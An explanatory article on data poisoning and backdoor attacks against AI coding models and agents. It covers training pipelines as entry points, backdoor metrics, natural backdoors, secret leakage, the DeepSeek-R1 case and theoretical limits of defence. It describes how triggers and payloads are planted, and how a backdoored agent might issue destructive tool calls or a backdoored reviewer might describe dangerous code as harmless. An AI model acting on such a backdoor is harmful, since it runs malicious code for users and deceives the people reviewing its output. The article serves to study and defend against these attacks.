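# Data poisoning and adversarial attacks on AI models that write software

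## Data poisoning and the training of coding models

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change how the trained machine-learning model behaves. A coding model is a large language model that completes, writes or runs software. Coding models learn largely from code published by strangers, so an attacker may be able to influence one without breaking into the company that makes it, by publishing code designed to do so where it is likely to be collected for training.

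The crudest poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything. Subtler attacks leave it working well on almost every request but plant one exception, called a backdoor. For example, the model might write an insecure line of code only when the request contains a certain word or file path. Both kinds of attack are deliberate, unlike accidental leakage, in which confidential code or passwords reach a model or its outputs by mistake.

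### How a coding model is made

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in text and code gathered mostly from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. Nobody can read that much, and almost anyone can add to the sources. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that very little stops a person from publishing or changing a public repository (a project's folder of code and its history) on sites such as GitHub.

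Many developers then continue pretraining on a mix that is mostly code. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an open recipe for this stage. Its repository data spans 14 programming languages and starts from a collection of public, permissively licensed projects that Nvidia assembled for its Nemotron 3 models. The recipe's filters remove duplicate files, outdated Python, oversized projects, repositories that contain server passwords or keys, and solutions to well-known coding tests. They also favour projects whose files refer to one another. These rules are sensible for quality and privacy, but none would remove a tidy, working function that someone had planted in a well-connected project.

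The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to fit it to a task. For coding agents (models that read a codebase, edit files and run commands to finish a job), *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes the dominant approach as fine-tuning on curated transcripts of agents at work, followed by reinforcement learning. These transcripts can come from outside the team that uses them. *CODESKILL* (2026), which teaches a small model to manage reusable skills for coding agents, started with a pool of transcripts downloaded from a public source and generated by another model, Qwen3-30B. Both the people who compile such a collection and those who trained the model that wrote the transcripts influence the behaviour of each model that learns from it.

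In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Outsiders can influence this stage even though the developer writes the scoring rules, because the tasks may be built from code that outsiders wrote. A team at Xiaomi and three universities built the 5,545 training tasks of *CodeMidas* (2026) from 3,185 open-source codebases, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that turns real repositories into environments where an agent can run code. The *CodeMidas* pipeline generates its tests by running the original code. If that code has a flaw and the tests capture the flawed behaviour, a solution that copies the flaw gets the full score.

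The last step turns the model into a product, either an assistant that answers requests or an agent. An agent needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its context and carries out its tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, describes the resulting loop. The harness gives the model the instructions, the available tools and the history so far. The model replies with a message or a tool call. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Outsiders' text enters at this step too, because the agent reads whatever files and web pages the task leads it to, but this text doesn't change the model's weights, at least at first.

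Poisoned data may also reach coding models after release, because some companies now train them on what users do. From 24 April 2026, GitHub trains its models on data from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of its Copilot assistant unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). GitHub says this data includes the suggestions users accept or edit, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and thumbs-up ratings. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, describes a system that turns live user interactions into a reinforcement-learning signal and produces a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) every five hours.

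Few coding models go through all these stages at a single developer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes a typical chain. The team started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter) with about a trillion parameters. They continued its pretraining on code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then ran reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that Cognition trained its coding model on top of Kimi K2.7, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning elsewhere. Companies that build on another developer's model inherit that developer's data as well as its skill, usually without seeing the data. Provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and whether anyone has changed it, would have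 to cover every step in such a chain.

### Poisoning within adversarial machine learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems. The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, from March 2025, covers four broad families of attack. Poisoning interferes with training. Evasion leaves the trained model unchanged and feeds it an adversarial input, one crafted to make it fail. With language models, these inputs are mostly manipulative prompts, including prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. Privacy attacks extract training data, weights or other confidential information. Misuse bypasses a developer's restrictions on a model so that it helps with something harmful.

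Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks further by what the attacker wants, knows and can access. The attacker may want to disrupt a system's availability, corrupt the integrity of its outputs, breach privacy or enable misuse. A white-box attacker has full information about the model and its training, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Access can mean the ability to query the model, or control over some of its training data, its weights or the documents the model reads while running.

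An outsider who plants code in a public repository can control some of the training data but little else, and rarely knows which repositories the developer will collect, what the filters will remove or how long training will last. However, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) observes that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the researchers check that the poison works under it. A high success rate in such a paper is therefore closer to a worst case for the defender than to a forecast of how often an outsider would succeed.

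Poisoning attacks differ in how much of a model's behavior they affect. Indiscriminate poisoning, which the NIST taxonomy calls availability poisoning, degrades a model across the board and is fairly easy to notice because ordinary measures of accuracy drop. Targeted poisoning changes the model's response only to a small number of chosen inputs. A backdoor ties the change to a trigger, which is the word, code pattern, file path or other feature that sets it off. The payload is what the model then does, such as writing a vulnerable line or running a command. Because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on every benchmark its developer runs.

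Vassilev and colleagues class backdoors as the only kind of attack in the literature that needs control over both the training data and the later input. That makes sense for an image classifier, because somebody has to stick the unusual patch on the stop sign. With a coding model, the attacker may not need to control the input, since Wang and colleagues note that innocent users may set off a backdoor themselves. If the trigger is the name of a common library or a type of configuration file, the attacker can publish the poisoned data and wait for programmers to supply the trigger.

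Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, and the victim then trains the model as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished, compromised model. They complain that the literature calls both simply "poisoning". In the *Kerkoporta* attack, the attacker fine-tunes a model on poisoned transcripts and publishes the result as an open-weight checkpoint. Under Fendley and colleagues' definitions this is model poisoning, even though the model is compromised through poisoned data. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint can set the proportion of poisoned data, test the backdoor and repair any side effects before release, but must then persuade people to download it. An attacker who poisons public data has none of that control, but may reach developers who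 would never use a stranger's model.

### Measuring a backdoor

Syros and colleagues specify a backdoor by three things, ⟨τ, π, ρ⟩. The trigger map τ takes an ordinary input x and inserts the trigger. The payload map π takes the proper output y and rewrites it into the one the attacker wants. The poison rate ρ is the share of the training data that carries the pair. Starting from a clean dataset D of inputs and outputs, the attacker picks a subset S containing ρ × |D| examples and turns it into the poisoned set

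D_p = { (τ(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ S }.

Training on these examples along with the clean ones teaches the model, f, to connect trigger and payload. Two probabilities then describe how well the backdoor works:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(τ(x)) = π(y) ]

false-trigger rate = Pr[ f(x) = π(y) ]

The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the payload appears, and the false-trigger rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which it appears. An attacker wants the first near 100%, the second near zero, and normal performance on everything else. Studies differ in what they count as the payload appearing. For a coding agent, Syros and colleagues require that the model produce the malicious tool call and that the harness accept it, which is a stricter test than finding suspicious text in an answer.

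In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 short functions, 50 of which a prankster has rewritten. Each of the 50 has a comment containing the word "marmalade", which is the trigger, and a loop counter named "teapot", which is the payload. The poison rate is 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%.

After training, a tester sends the model 200 requests with "marmalade" in a comment, and 180 of the replies contain a counter called "teapot". The attack success rate is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. The tester then sends 1,000 requests without the word and finds three teapots, so the false-trigger rate is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. (A careful tester would put the same requests to a model trained on the original functions, in case teapots occur naturally.)

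That 0.3% false-trigger rate would be enough to expose the prank. Suppose the model handles a million requests, and 100 of them mention marmalade. Those 100 would produce about 90 teapots. The other 999,900 would produce about 3,000, and someone would notice. When the trigger is rare, a backdoor stays hidden only if its false-trigger rate is very low, and a test of 1,000 clean requests is too small to establish that.

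The example also shows the difference between the poison rate and the poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples. If the same 50 functions were in a training set of 10 million, the count would still be 50, but the rate would fall to 0.0005%. Wang and colleagues stress that an attacker working through public repositories can control the number of poisoned examples but not the size of the dataset. Larger training sets protect a model by diluting the poison only if the attack's success depends on the rate rather than the count.

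### Why code is a special target

A bad sentence from a poisoned chatbot does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, but a vulnerable line of code runs whenever the program containing it does. An agent can run code as soon as the model writes it. According to Syros and colleagues, the harness executes the model's calls, often with the same privileges as the user. The payload can then be a command that deletes files, copies them elsewhere or installs something, and only the agent's permissions limit the damage.

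Code also gets reused. A function written for one product ends up in a shared library and then in other products, and if the repository is public, the next generation of models may train on it. An insecure function usually returns the right answer and passes its tests, so no one has a reason to look at it again.

It is harder to establish how much AI-written code people actually read. Syros and colleagues describe agents working "with limited human supervision", but do not measure that supervision. The size of the changes gives some idea of the reviewer's task, since a bad line is harder to find in a larger change. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a median of 181 changed lines per task in a test set that Cursor drew from its own engineers' sessions, against 7 to 10 in two popular public benchmarks. Reviewers have also begun to rely on models. Wang and colleagues describe tools that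 summarise a proposed change for the person who must approve it, and warn that a backdoored summariser could describe dangerous code as harmless.

Compilers, test suites and security scanners can check code in ways that aren't possible for an essay, so a clumsy payload has more chances of being caught. But these tools examine the code a model produces, while the backdoor is in the model's weights, which no equivalent tool can inspect.

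### Origins

Data poisoning predates coding models. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 another group sent spam containing words common in legitimate mail, and the spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking legitimate messages. Both attacks were indiscriminate, meant to make the system useless. The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, came in 2017. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to mislabel any image with the patch. Researchers later applied the idea to language models and then to coding models, including models that suggest insecure code to programmers. Poisoning had already occurred outside research. Around 2016 Twitter users corrupted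 Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day, and spammers sent millions of emails in attempts to retrain Gmail's filter. Those attacks relied on systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them, which is a reason to monitor coding tools that now do the same.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of what is known about poisoned coding models comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers poison a dataset, train a model on it and count how often the payload appears. These experiments are the best way to establish that an attack works and what affects it. But in most of them the researchers add the poison directly to the training data, so the results don't show that an outsider could get the same poison past a real company's data collection and filtering.

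Theoretical results can apply to models and datasets of any size, including those too large for experiments. A proof can set a limit on how much poisoned data an attack needs or on what any detector could find, but the limit is guaranteed only if the proof's assumptions hold, and real training pipelines tend to break some of them.

Field observation shows which routes into training data are open outside the laboratory and which incidents have been recorded. One confirmed case proves that an attack is possible in practice, but an absence of cases proves much less, because a working backdoor stays hidden until it is triggered. Threat assessments from governments and security firms cover who would have the motive and means to attack, which the technical work does not cover. They are informed judgements, often based on material that readers cannot check, and a judgement that a state could poison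 a model is not evidence that it has done so.

Trials of defences measure how many known attacks a filter or detector stops, how many false alarms it raises, and how much performance is lost. A trial that uses only known attacks is a fairly easy test, because it leaves out attackers who have studied the defence and adapted to it. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers rely on, so people adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new technique can defeat them.

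## How deliberate poisoning differs from accidental leakage

A forgotten password and a planted function can both reach a coding model through a file in a public repository. The password may then leak to anyone who can induce the model to repeat it. The planted function instead changes what the model writes for people who have never seen that repository. In computer security terms, leakage harms confidentiality, while poisoning usually harms integrity, the assurance that a system does what its makers intended.

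Accidental contamination falls between deliberate poisoning and accidental leakage. Public code contains many ordinary mistakes, and a model that trains on it learns some of them. These mistakes unintentionally change the model's behaviour, whereas poisoning does so on purpose.

| | Accidental leakage | Accidental contamination | Deliberate poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | None | None | An attacker wants a certain behaviour |
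| Direction | Information gets out | Bad habits get in | An attacker's influence gets in |
| Property harmed | Confidentiality | Integrity | Integrity, or availability if the whole model gets worse |
| Statistical pattern | Scattered strings, with often-repeated ones likeliest to reappear | Common flaws across many kinds of request | For a backdoor, a strong link between one trigger and one payload |
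| Remedy | Revoke the secret, clean the data | Train on better examples, check the output | Find the poison and retrain, or discard the model |

The row on statistical patterns describes tendencies, and the hard cases are the exceptions to it.

### Secrets that get out

Leakage can also happen without a crawler, when employees paste company data into a chatbot. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reported that Samsung's Device Solutions division found three cases in spring 2023 of engineers uploading sensitive company information to ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2023), one employee reportedly pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get minutes. Dark Reading relayed a report that Samsung first limited questions to 1,024 bytes. Samsung then temporarily banned such chatbots. In the memo announcing the ban, which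 The Japan Times (2023) described, Samsung worried that the data was now on outside servers, where the company would have trouble deleting it, and that other users could end up seeing it. The memo did not report that any other users had seen it.

Coding agents make this sort of leak easier because they read project files without anyone pasting them in. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites one user's allegation that a tool called ZCode uploaded snapshots of entire workspaces without clear consent. The snapshots allegedly included the full history of changes, which can preserve passwords that a programmer has since deleted.

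Much more is known about secrets on the public web. Most are API keys, strings that let a program log in to an online service. In *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) scanned the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. Despite the title, he had no access to DeepSeek's own dataset. He found 11,908 secrets that still worked, on 2.76 million of 2.67 billion pages, or about one in a thousand. One key appeared 57,029 times, and language models are disproportionately likely to reproduce strings that appear often in their training data.

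GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub commits (saved changes to a project) during 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. Commits made with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code contained secrets 3.2% of the time, against 1.5% for all public commits, though GitGuardian notes that a person still decides what to publish. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined 10 million websites as a browser would display them and found 1,748 credentials for 14 service providers. The credentials often stayed up for months or years.

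A model cannot necessarily repeat every secret in its training data. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which produced 2,702 plausible-looking secrets, but only 200 of them appeared on GitHub. Two keys worked, and both were examples from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company. Copilot may have made up many of the rest in the right format.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models and reported six keys: three from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. Each had a public match on GitHub. For ethical reasons they did not try the keys, so nobody knows whether any still worked, and six selected examples cannot establish how often a model outputs a real key. The examples show that memorised secrets can be extracted from a commercial model through its ordinary interface. Zhao and colleagues extracted the keys deliberately,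 although the original leak was presumably an accident.

Models memorise more than secrets. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that coding models reproduced software licences, which recur in many repositories, as well as documentation, data structures and some unique pieces of code. The measured rates were low, but they are lower bounds because the test could not detect everything a model had memorised.

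The owner of a leaked key can revoke it, which makes the model's copy useless. Leon persuaded the most affected services to revoke or replace several thousand keys. Many owners never revoke theirs, however. Of the credentials GitGuardian retested that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Proprietary source code cannot be revoked, and neither can a backdoor. A developer who suspects poisoning has to find the harmful examples, possibly without knowing the trigger, and then retrain the model.

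### Insecure habits from ordinary code

Leon's scan is also relevant to contamination, because writing keys directly into a program is bad practice whether or not the keys work. Training doesn't distinguish live keys from expired or made-up ones, so a model can learn to write keys into code from all of them. Leon thinks this "likely contributes" to assistants recommending the practice, but says later training and the wording of the request matter too. GitGuardian found that popular setup guides for MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, also often recommend putting keys directly into configuration files.

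The classic measurement is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), which gave Copilot programming tasks where a security mistake was easy to make. About 44% of its code was vulnerable. Some kinds of flaw were much more common than others, but none needed a trigger word to appear. A replication, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), found fewer vulnerable suggestions in several categories and none in the tasks on improper input validation. Part of the improvement came from changes in the scanning software rather than in Copilot.

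Poisoning is hard to detect because clean models also write insecure code. For example, a clean model writes some hard-coded passwords, so finding one, or even a hundred, is no evidence that an attacker trained the model to produce them. An investigator needs a clean model for comparison, and should look for a jump in the rate of hard-coded passwords when requests contain a particular feature.

### Natural backdoors

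Even a jump of that kind may have an innocent cause. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found small patterns that acted like backdoor triggers in image and text classifiers that nobody had attacked. In *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues looked for such "natural backdoors" in code models using trigger inversion, a technique other researchers had developed to find planted backdoors.

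The method starts with a clean model *f*, a sample of ordinary code and a target answer *y*, such as "this code has no defect". It then searches for a short sequence of tokens *t* that pushes the model towards that answer when it replaces a variable or function name:

t* = the t that minimises the average of L( f(x ⊕ t), y )

Here x ⊕ t is a piece of code x with the sequence t inserted, and L is the loss, a number that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in y. The search starts with random tokens and repeatedly uses the model's gradients to choose replacements that lower the loss. If one sequence flips the model's answer for many different pieces of code, it is a natural trigger.

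Chen and colleagues found such triggers in all the models they tested, but their success rates varied widely. In defect detection, the average attack success rate was 68% for UniXcoder, 38% for CodeBERT and 6% for CodeT5. In code summarisation, it was 5% for StarCoder and 7% for DeepSeek-Coder. In one example, StarCoder correctly summarised a function as closing an item, but after the name `id` was changed to `jupyter_eid`, it said the function opened a project. Because GPT-3.5's weights are closed, they searched for triggers using a small model trained to imitate it. One of these triggers worked on GPT-3.5 12% of the time, and two others failed. Planted backdoors in the same study succeeded almost every time in defect detection.

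The high figures should be discounted somewhat. The defect detectors were right only 60 to 66% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so it isn't surprising that a carefully chosen name could change their answers. It is also questionable how natural the triggers are, since an optimiser built them. Some resemble adversarial inputs, with combinations that a programmer would be unlikely to write by chance. Chen and colleagues reply that the search exposes associations the model had already learned from its data.

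They have some evidence for this. For each token in the training data, they calculated how often it occurred alongside the target answer, and flagged tokens more than three standard deviations above the average. Every trigger they examined in this way contained at least one flagged token, and removing that token weakened the trigger much more than removing a different one. In code search, for example, one trigger containing "filename" raised code to an average position 31% of the way down the results, compared with 41% when that word was removed. Changing training settings such as the learning rate made little difference. So a skewed dataset can produce something that looks like a weak backdoor even without an attacker.

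In CodeBERT's deeper layers, code with a planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while code with a natural trigger stayed mixed in with other code. This difference might one day help distinguish attacks from accidents, but the comparison covers only a small, old model and published attacks that were not designed to imitate a natural bias.

### Where the categories cross

An attacker can also use poisoning to cause leakage. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) hid a random six-digit number after a passage of text in a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on the set. The attacker ranked all million possible numbers by the likelihood the trained model assigned to each. The median rank of the right number was 9,018th without poisoning and 230th with 64 poisoned insertions.

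The attacker, who didn't know the secret, filled the poison with copies of the text that came before it, each followed by the same wrong continuation. The model learned to predict that continuation with high confidence and gave every real six-digit number a very low probability. Because those probabilities were all similarly low, the slight increase from the true number's one appearance in the training data was easier to detect.

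The drop from 9,018 guesses to 230 also required a strong assumption, that the attacker had chosen the text in front of the secret. An attacker who only knew that text gained much less. Tramèr and colleagues measure the gain in bits of "exposure", where each extra bit halves the number of guesses. Exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, so the attacker needed about 3.5 times fewer guesses. The attacker also had to know at least eight tokens of the preceding text. This may be easier with code than with Wikipedia, because the code for calling a given service is usually public and standardised, as Zhao and colleagues observe. *Truth Serum* did not test that, or a model anywhere near the size of today's.

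Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a system without integrity can't guarantee privacy. Differential privacy is a defence against both accidental leakage and poisoning. This way of training limits how much any single person's data can affect the model, and its mathematical guarantee holds even if other people's data is malicious.

Leaks can also help a poisoner. A stolen credential with permission to change a respected project would let an attacker plant code under a trusted name, which is more likely to get through a developer's filters than code from a new account. Such credentials are fairly common. GitGuardian analysed data from the second wave of Shai-Hulud, a 2025 attack that spread through software packages, and found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines. Of those machines, 59% were automated servers that build and test software. Leaked source code could also reveal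 a company's internal library names, and an attacker might use one as a trigger that hardly anyone outside the company would set off.

### A disputed case: DeepSeek-R1

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), the security company CrowdStrike reported behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 that could be mistaken for a backdoor. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the open-weight model that January. CrowdStrike ran the raw 671-billion-parameter model itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's website or app could affect the results.

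The testers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security. Before each task, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code and added details irrelevant to the work, for example that the client was a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran every task five times in each of 121 such configurations, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

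DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative change; the absolute difference is 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and of Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, the model built a website for a Uyghur community group several times, always with severe flaws. One version left the administrator's page open to anyone. The site it built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

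Each configuration produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, a gap this wide would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Among some 120 configurations, a few would differ that much by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant results for several modifiers, but gives no p-values and mentions no correction for the number of comparisons. It published few of the individual rates, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had to guess some of the others. CrowdStrike also doesn't say whether the grading model's input included the political terms, which might have influenced its scores.

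On the other hand, if the biases were due to chance, they would not be expected to line up with the subjects that the Chinese government is most sensitive about. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed similar and often stronger biases. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied, and this difference is too large to be noise. Sometimes it worked out a detailed plan before refusing. Something in its training evidently made it treat the subject differently.

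CrowdStrike says it can't establish the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow matter unexpectedly changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply could have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that association could then have made its code less careful. On this account, somebody intended the censorship but not the vulnerabilities. Another unintentional cause could be a natural backdoor, if these groups' names happened to appear near poor code in the training data.

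The hostile explanation is that someone intended the vulnerabilities, either the developer or an outsider who poisoned data that the developer collected. If this is a backdoor, it is a weak one. Even if every vulnerable answer counts as the payload, the attack success rate is 27.2% and the false-trigger rate is 19%. A saboteur would also presumably want a specific flaw they knew how to exploit, whereas the published examples show a variety of mistakes, including code that doesn't run. But a patient attacker might prefer a small effect that is easy to deny.

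Several further tests could help to separate these explanations:

- **The flaws themselves.** The same exploitable weakness recurring across unrelated tasks would suggest design. A general decline in quality fits a side effect better.
- **Other disliked groups.** If code for any group the model regards as bad gets worse, the association is probably general. CrowdStrike's list of modifiers included the Islamic State, but it gives no figure for it.
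- **Earlier checkpoints.** An effect that appears only after the political training would count against a bias from pretraining, though the developer could have added insecure examples at the same stage.
- **A reconstruction.** Researchers could give a clean model similar political training with no insecure code in it. If the same weakness appeared, the innocent explanation would be sufficient.
- **The training data and records.** Examples pairing "Tibet" with subtly broken code would be strong evidence of poisoning, especially if their provenance led to a single source.

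Only the last of these directly concerns intent. Behaviour alone seldom proves intent, because a biased dataset can produce behaviour that resembles a weak backdoor, and an attacker can design a backdoor to look like bias. Even a folder of poisoned examples would not establish who wrote them or whether DeepSeek knew they were there.

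## What theory says about the amount of poison and the limits of detection

CrowdStrike could test DeepSeek-R1 only with the triggers its staff thought of, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible trigger, or every test a defender could run, if its assumptions hold.

### Poison and average accuracy

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that sorts inputs into two classes after training on labelled examples. Each example is honest with probability 1 − β. Otherwise it comes from an adversary, who has unlimited computing power and knows both the right answers and the learner's internal state. The learner must get its error on honest inputs below ε, whatever distribution those inputs come from. Kearns and Li proved that, for all but trivial tasks, no learner can guarantee this once β reaches

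ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error of 1%, the limit is 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99%.

The proof constructs two rules that produce identical training data after poisoning. Suppose a model is learning to label code as safe or unsafe, and the rules disagree about two functions, u and w. Under rule A, u is safe and w is unsafe, and under rule B the reverse is true. Whichever function is safe makes up 1% of the honest safe examples, and the other makes up 1% of the honest unsafe ones. If rule A is true, then of 10,000 examples labelled safe, about 9,901 are honest, and 99 of those are u. The adversary fills the remaining 99 places with w. If rule B is true, the adversary inserts u instead, and the training set again contains 99 of each. The adversary does the same with the unsafe examples. The learner can only guess which rule is true, and a wrong guess mislabels 1% of the safe code and 1% of the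 unsafe code. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

This adversary replaces examples selected at random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also considers "nasty noise", where the adversary picks the examples to corrupt, as someone who took over a respected repository might. The limit also applies to this stronger adversary.

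Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can succeed if β is below ε/4, at least when it has a finite set of rules to choose from. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample, although finding that rule may take impractically long. A learner aiming for 1% error can therefore tolerate just under 0.25% poison. In a training set of 11 trillion tokens, 0.25% is 27.5 billion tokens, which is more than most attackers could plant.

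The bound does not rule out backdoors, because it concerns average error. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a backdoor that works every time adds at most one error per million inputs. A model with an error of 0.5% would rise to at most 0.5001%, still within the 1% target. Kearns and Li remark that a learner may "ignore" extremely rare examples, since they contribute so little error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic work considered only attackers who want to raise the overall error rate, not those who want mistakes on particular inputs.

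A developer could try to exclude the backdoor by demanding an error below one in a million, but the tolerable share of poison would then also be below one in a million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports backdooring a model of 13 billion weights with 250 documents, which made up about 1.6 in every million of its training tokens.

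### Count and share

Theory specific to backdoors is more favourable to the attacker. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when a learner can fit the clean data perfectly and still have room for an unrelated rule about triggered inputs. They call this room memorisation capacity. In their setting, a backdoor is possible if the capacity is at least one and impossible if it is zero.

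A simple case is a linear classifier that receives d numbers per input, when the real data varies in only s directions. The clean data doesn't constrain the other d − s directions, so an attacker can put the trigger in one of them and teach the model any response to it. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε_adv,

where ε_adv is the backdoor's permitted failure rate and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the classifier is: it is the largest number of points that the classifier can label in every possible combination. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in the formula. In this setting, then, collecting more clean data lowers the poison rate without stopping the attack.

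Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that even one poisoned example can backdoor linear models and some simple neural networks. The attacker does not need any individual training examples but must know the size of the training set, the range of the inputs and details of the training method. For linear classifiers, the strength of the poisoned example in the proof grows with the size of the training set, so it may be an obvious outlier. They found that much weaker examples worked on real datasets, but they did not study whether a filter would catch them.

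Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out exactly how an attacker can trade the amount of poison against the strength of the trigger. They compared a linear model with a single artificial neuron that can adapt to a feature of the data. If the attacker uses a hundredth as much poison, the trigger must be 10 times as strong to fool the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong to fool the adaptive neuron. Accuracy on clean data hardly changes in either case. They suggest these results may explain why the number of poisoned documents needed in experiments stays nearly constant. However, a single neuron separating two groups of points is much simpler than a language model, and text has no obvious equivalent of a trigger that is 3.2 times as strong.

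### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Some defences come with a guarantee about each individual answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes one in which a developer divides the training data into k slices and trains a separate model on each. All k models answer every query, and the system returns the most common answer. A hash function, which computes a number from an example's content, assigns each example to a slice, so adding an example never moves the others.

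Suppose an attacker adds one poisoned example. It lands in one slice and affects one model. The worst that model can do is switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After p poisoned examples, the gap has narrowed by at most 2p, so the winner is certain to survive if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2p.

Changing an existing example counts as two attacks, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in different slices. Training must also be deterministic, so that each model depends only on the contents of its own slice. Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds to ensure this.

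The certificate also covers backdoors, so the ensemble gives a triggered input the same answer it would have given without the poison. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, this guarantee protects the user only if the trigger alone doesn't fool clean models.

To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winner must lead by more than 500 votes. That requires at least 501 models, even if they all agree. A 75–25 split between the winner and the runner-up requires more than 1,000 models, and a 60–40 split requires more than 2,500.

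Levine and Feizi achieved guarantees of this size on a very easy task. For at least half the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their method guarantees the same prediction even if an attacker inserts or deletes more than 500 training images. This requires more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 60 of the 60,000 training images, which is enough to learn to read digits reasonably well. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the guarantee covers only nine insertions or deletions.

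Language models need far more data. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, following a common rule of 20 tokens per weight. Dividing that data among 501 models would give each about 519 million tokens, enough by the same rule for a model with 26 million weights. Even with 11 trillion tokens, each model could have only about 1.1 billion weights, roughly a thousandth the size of Kimi K2.5. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer.

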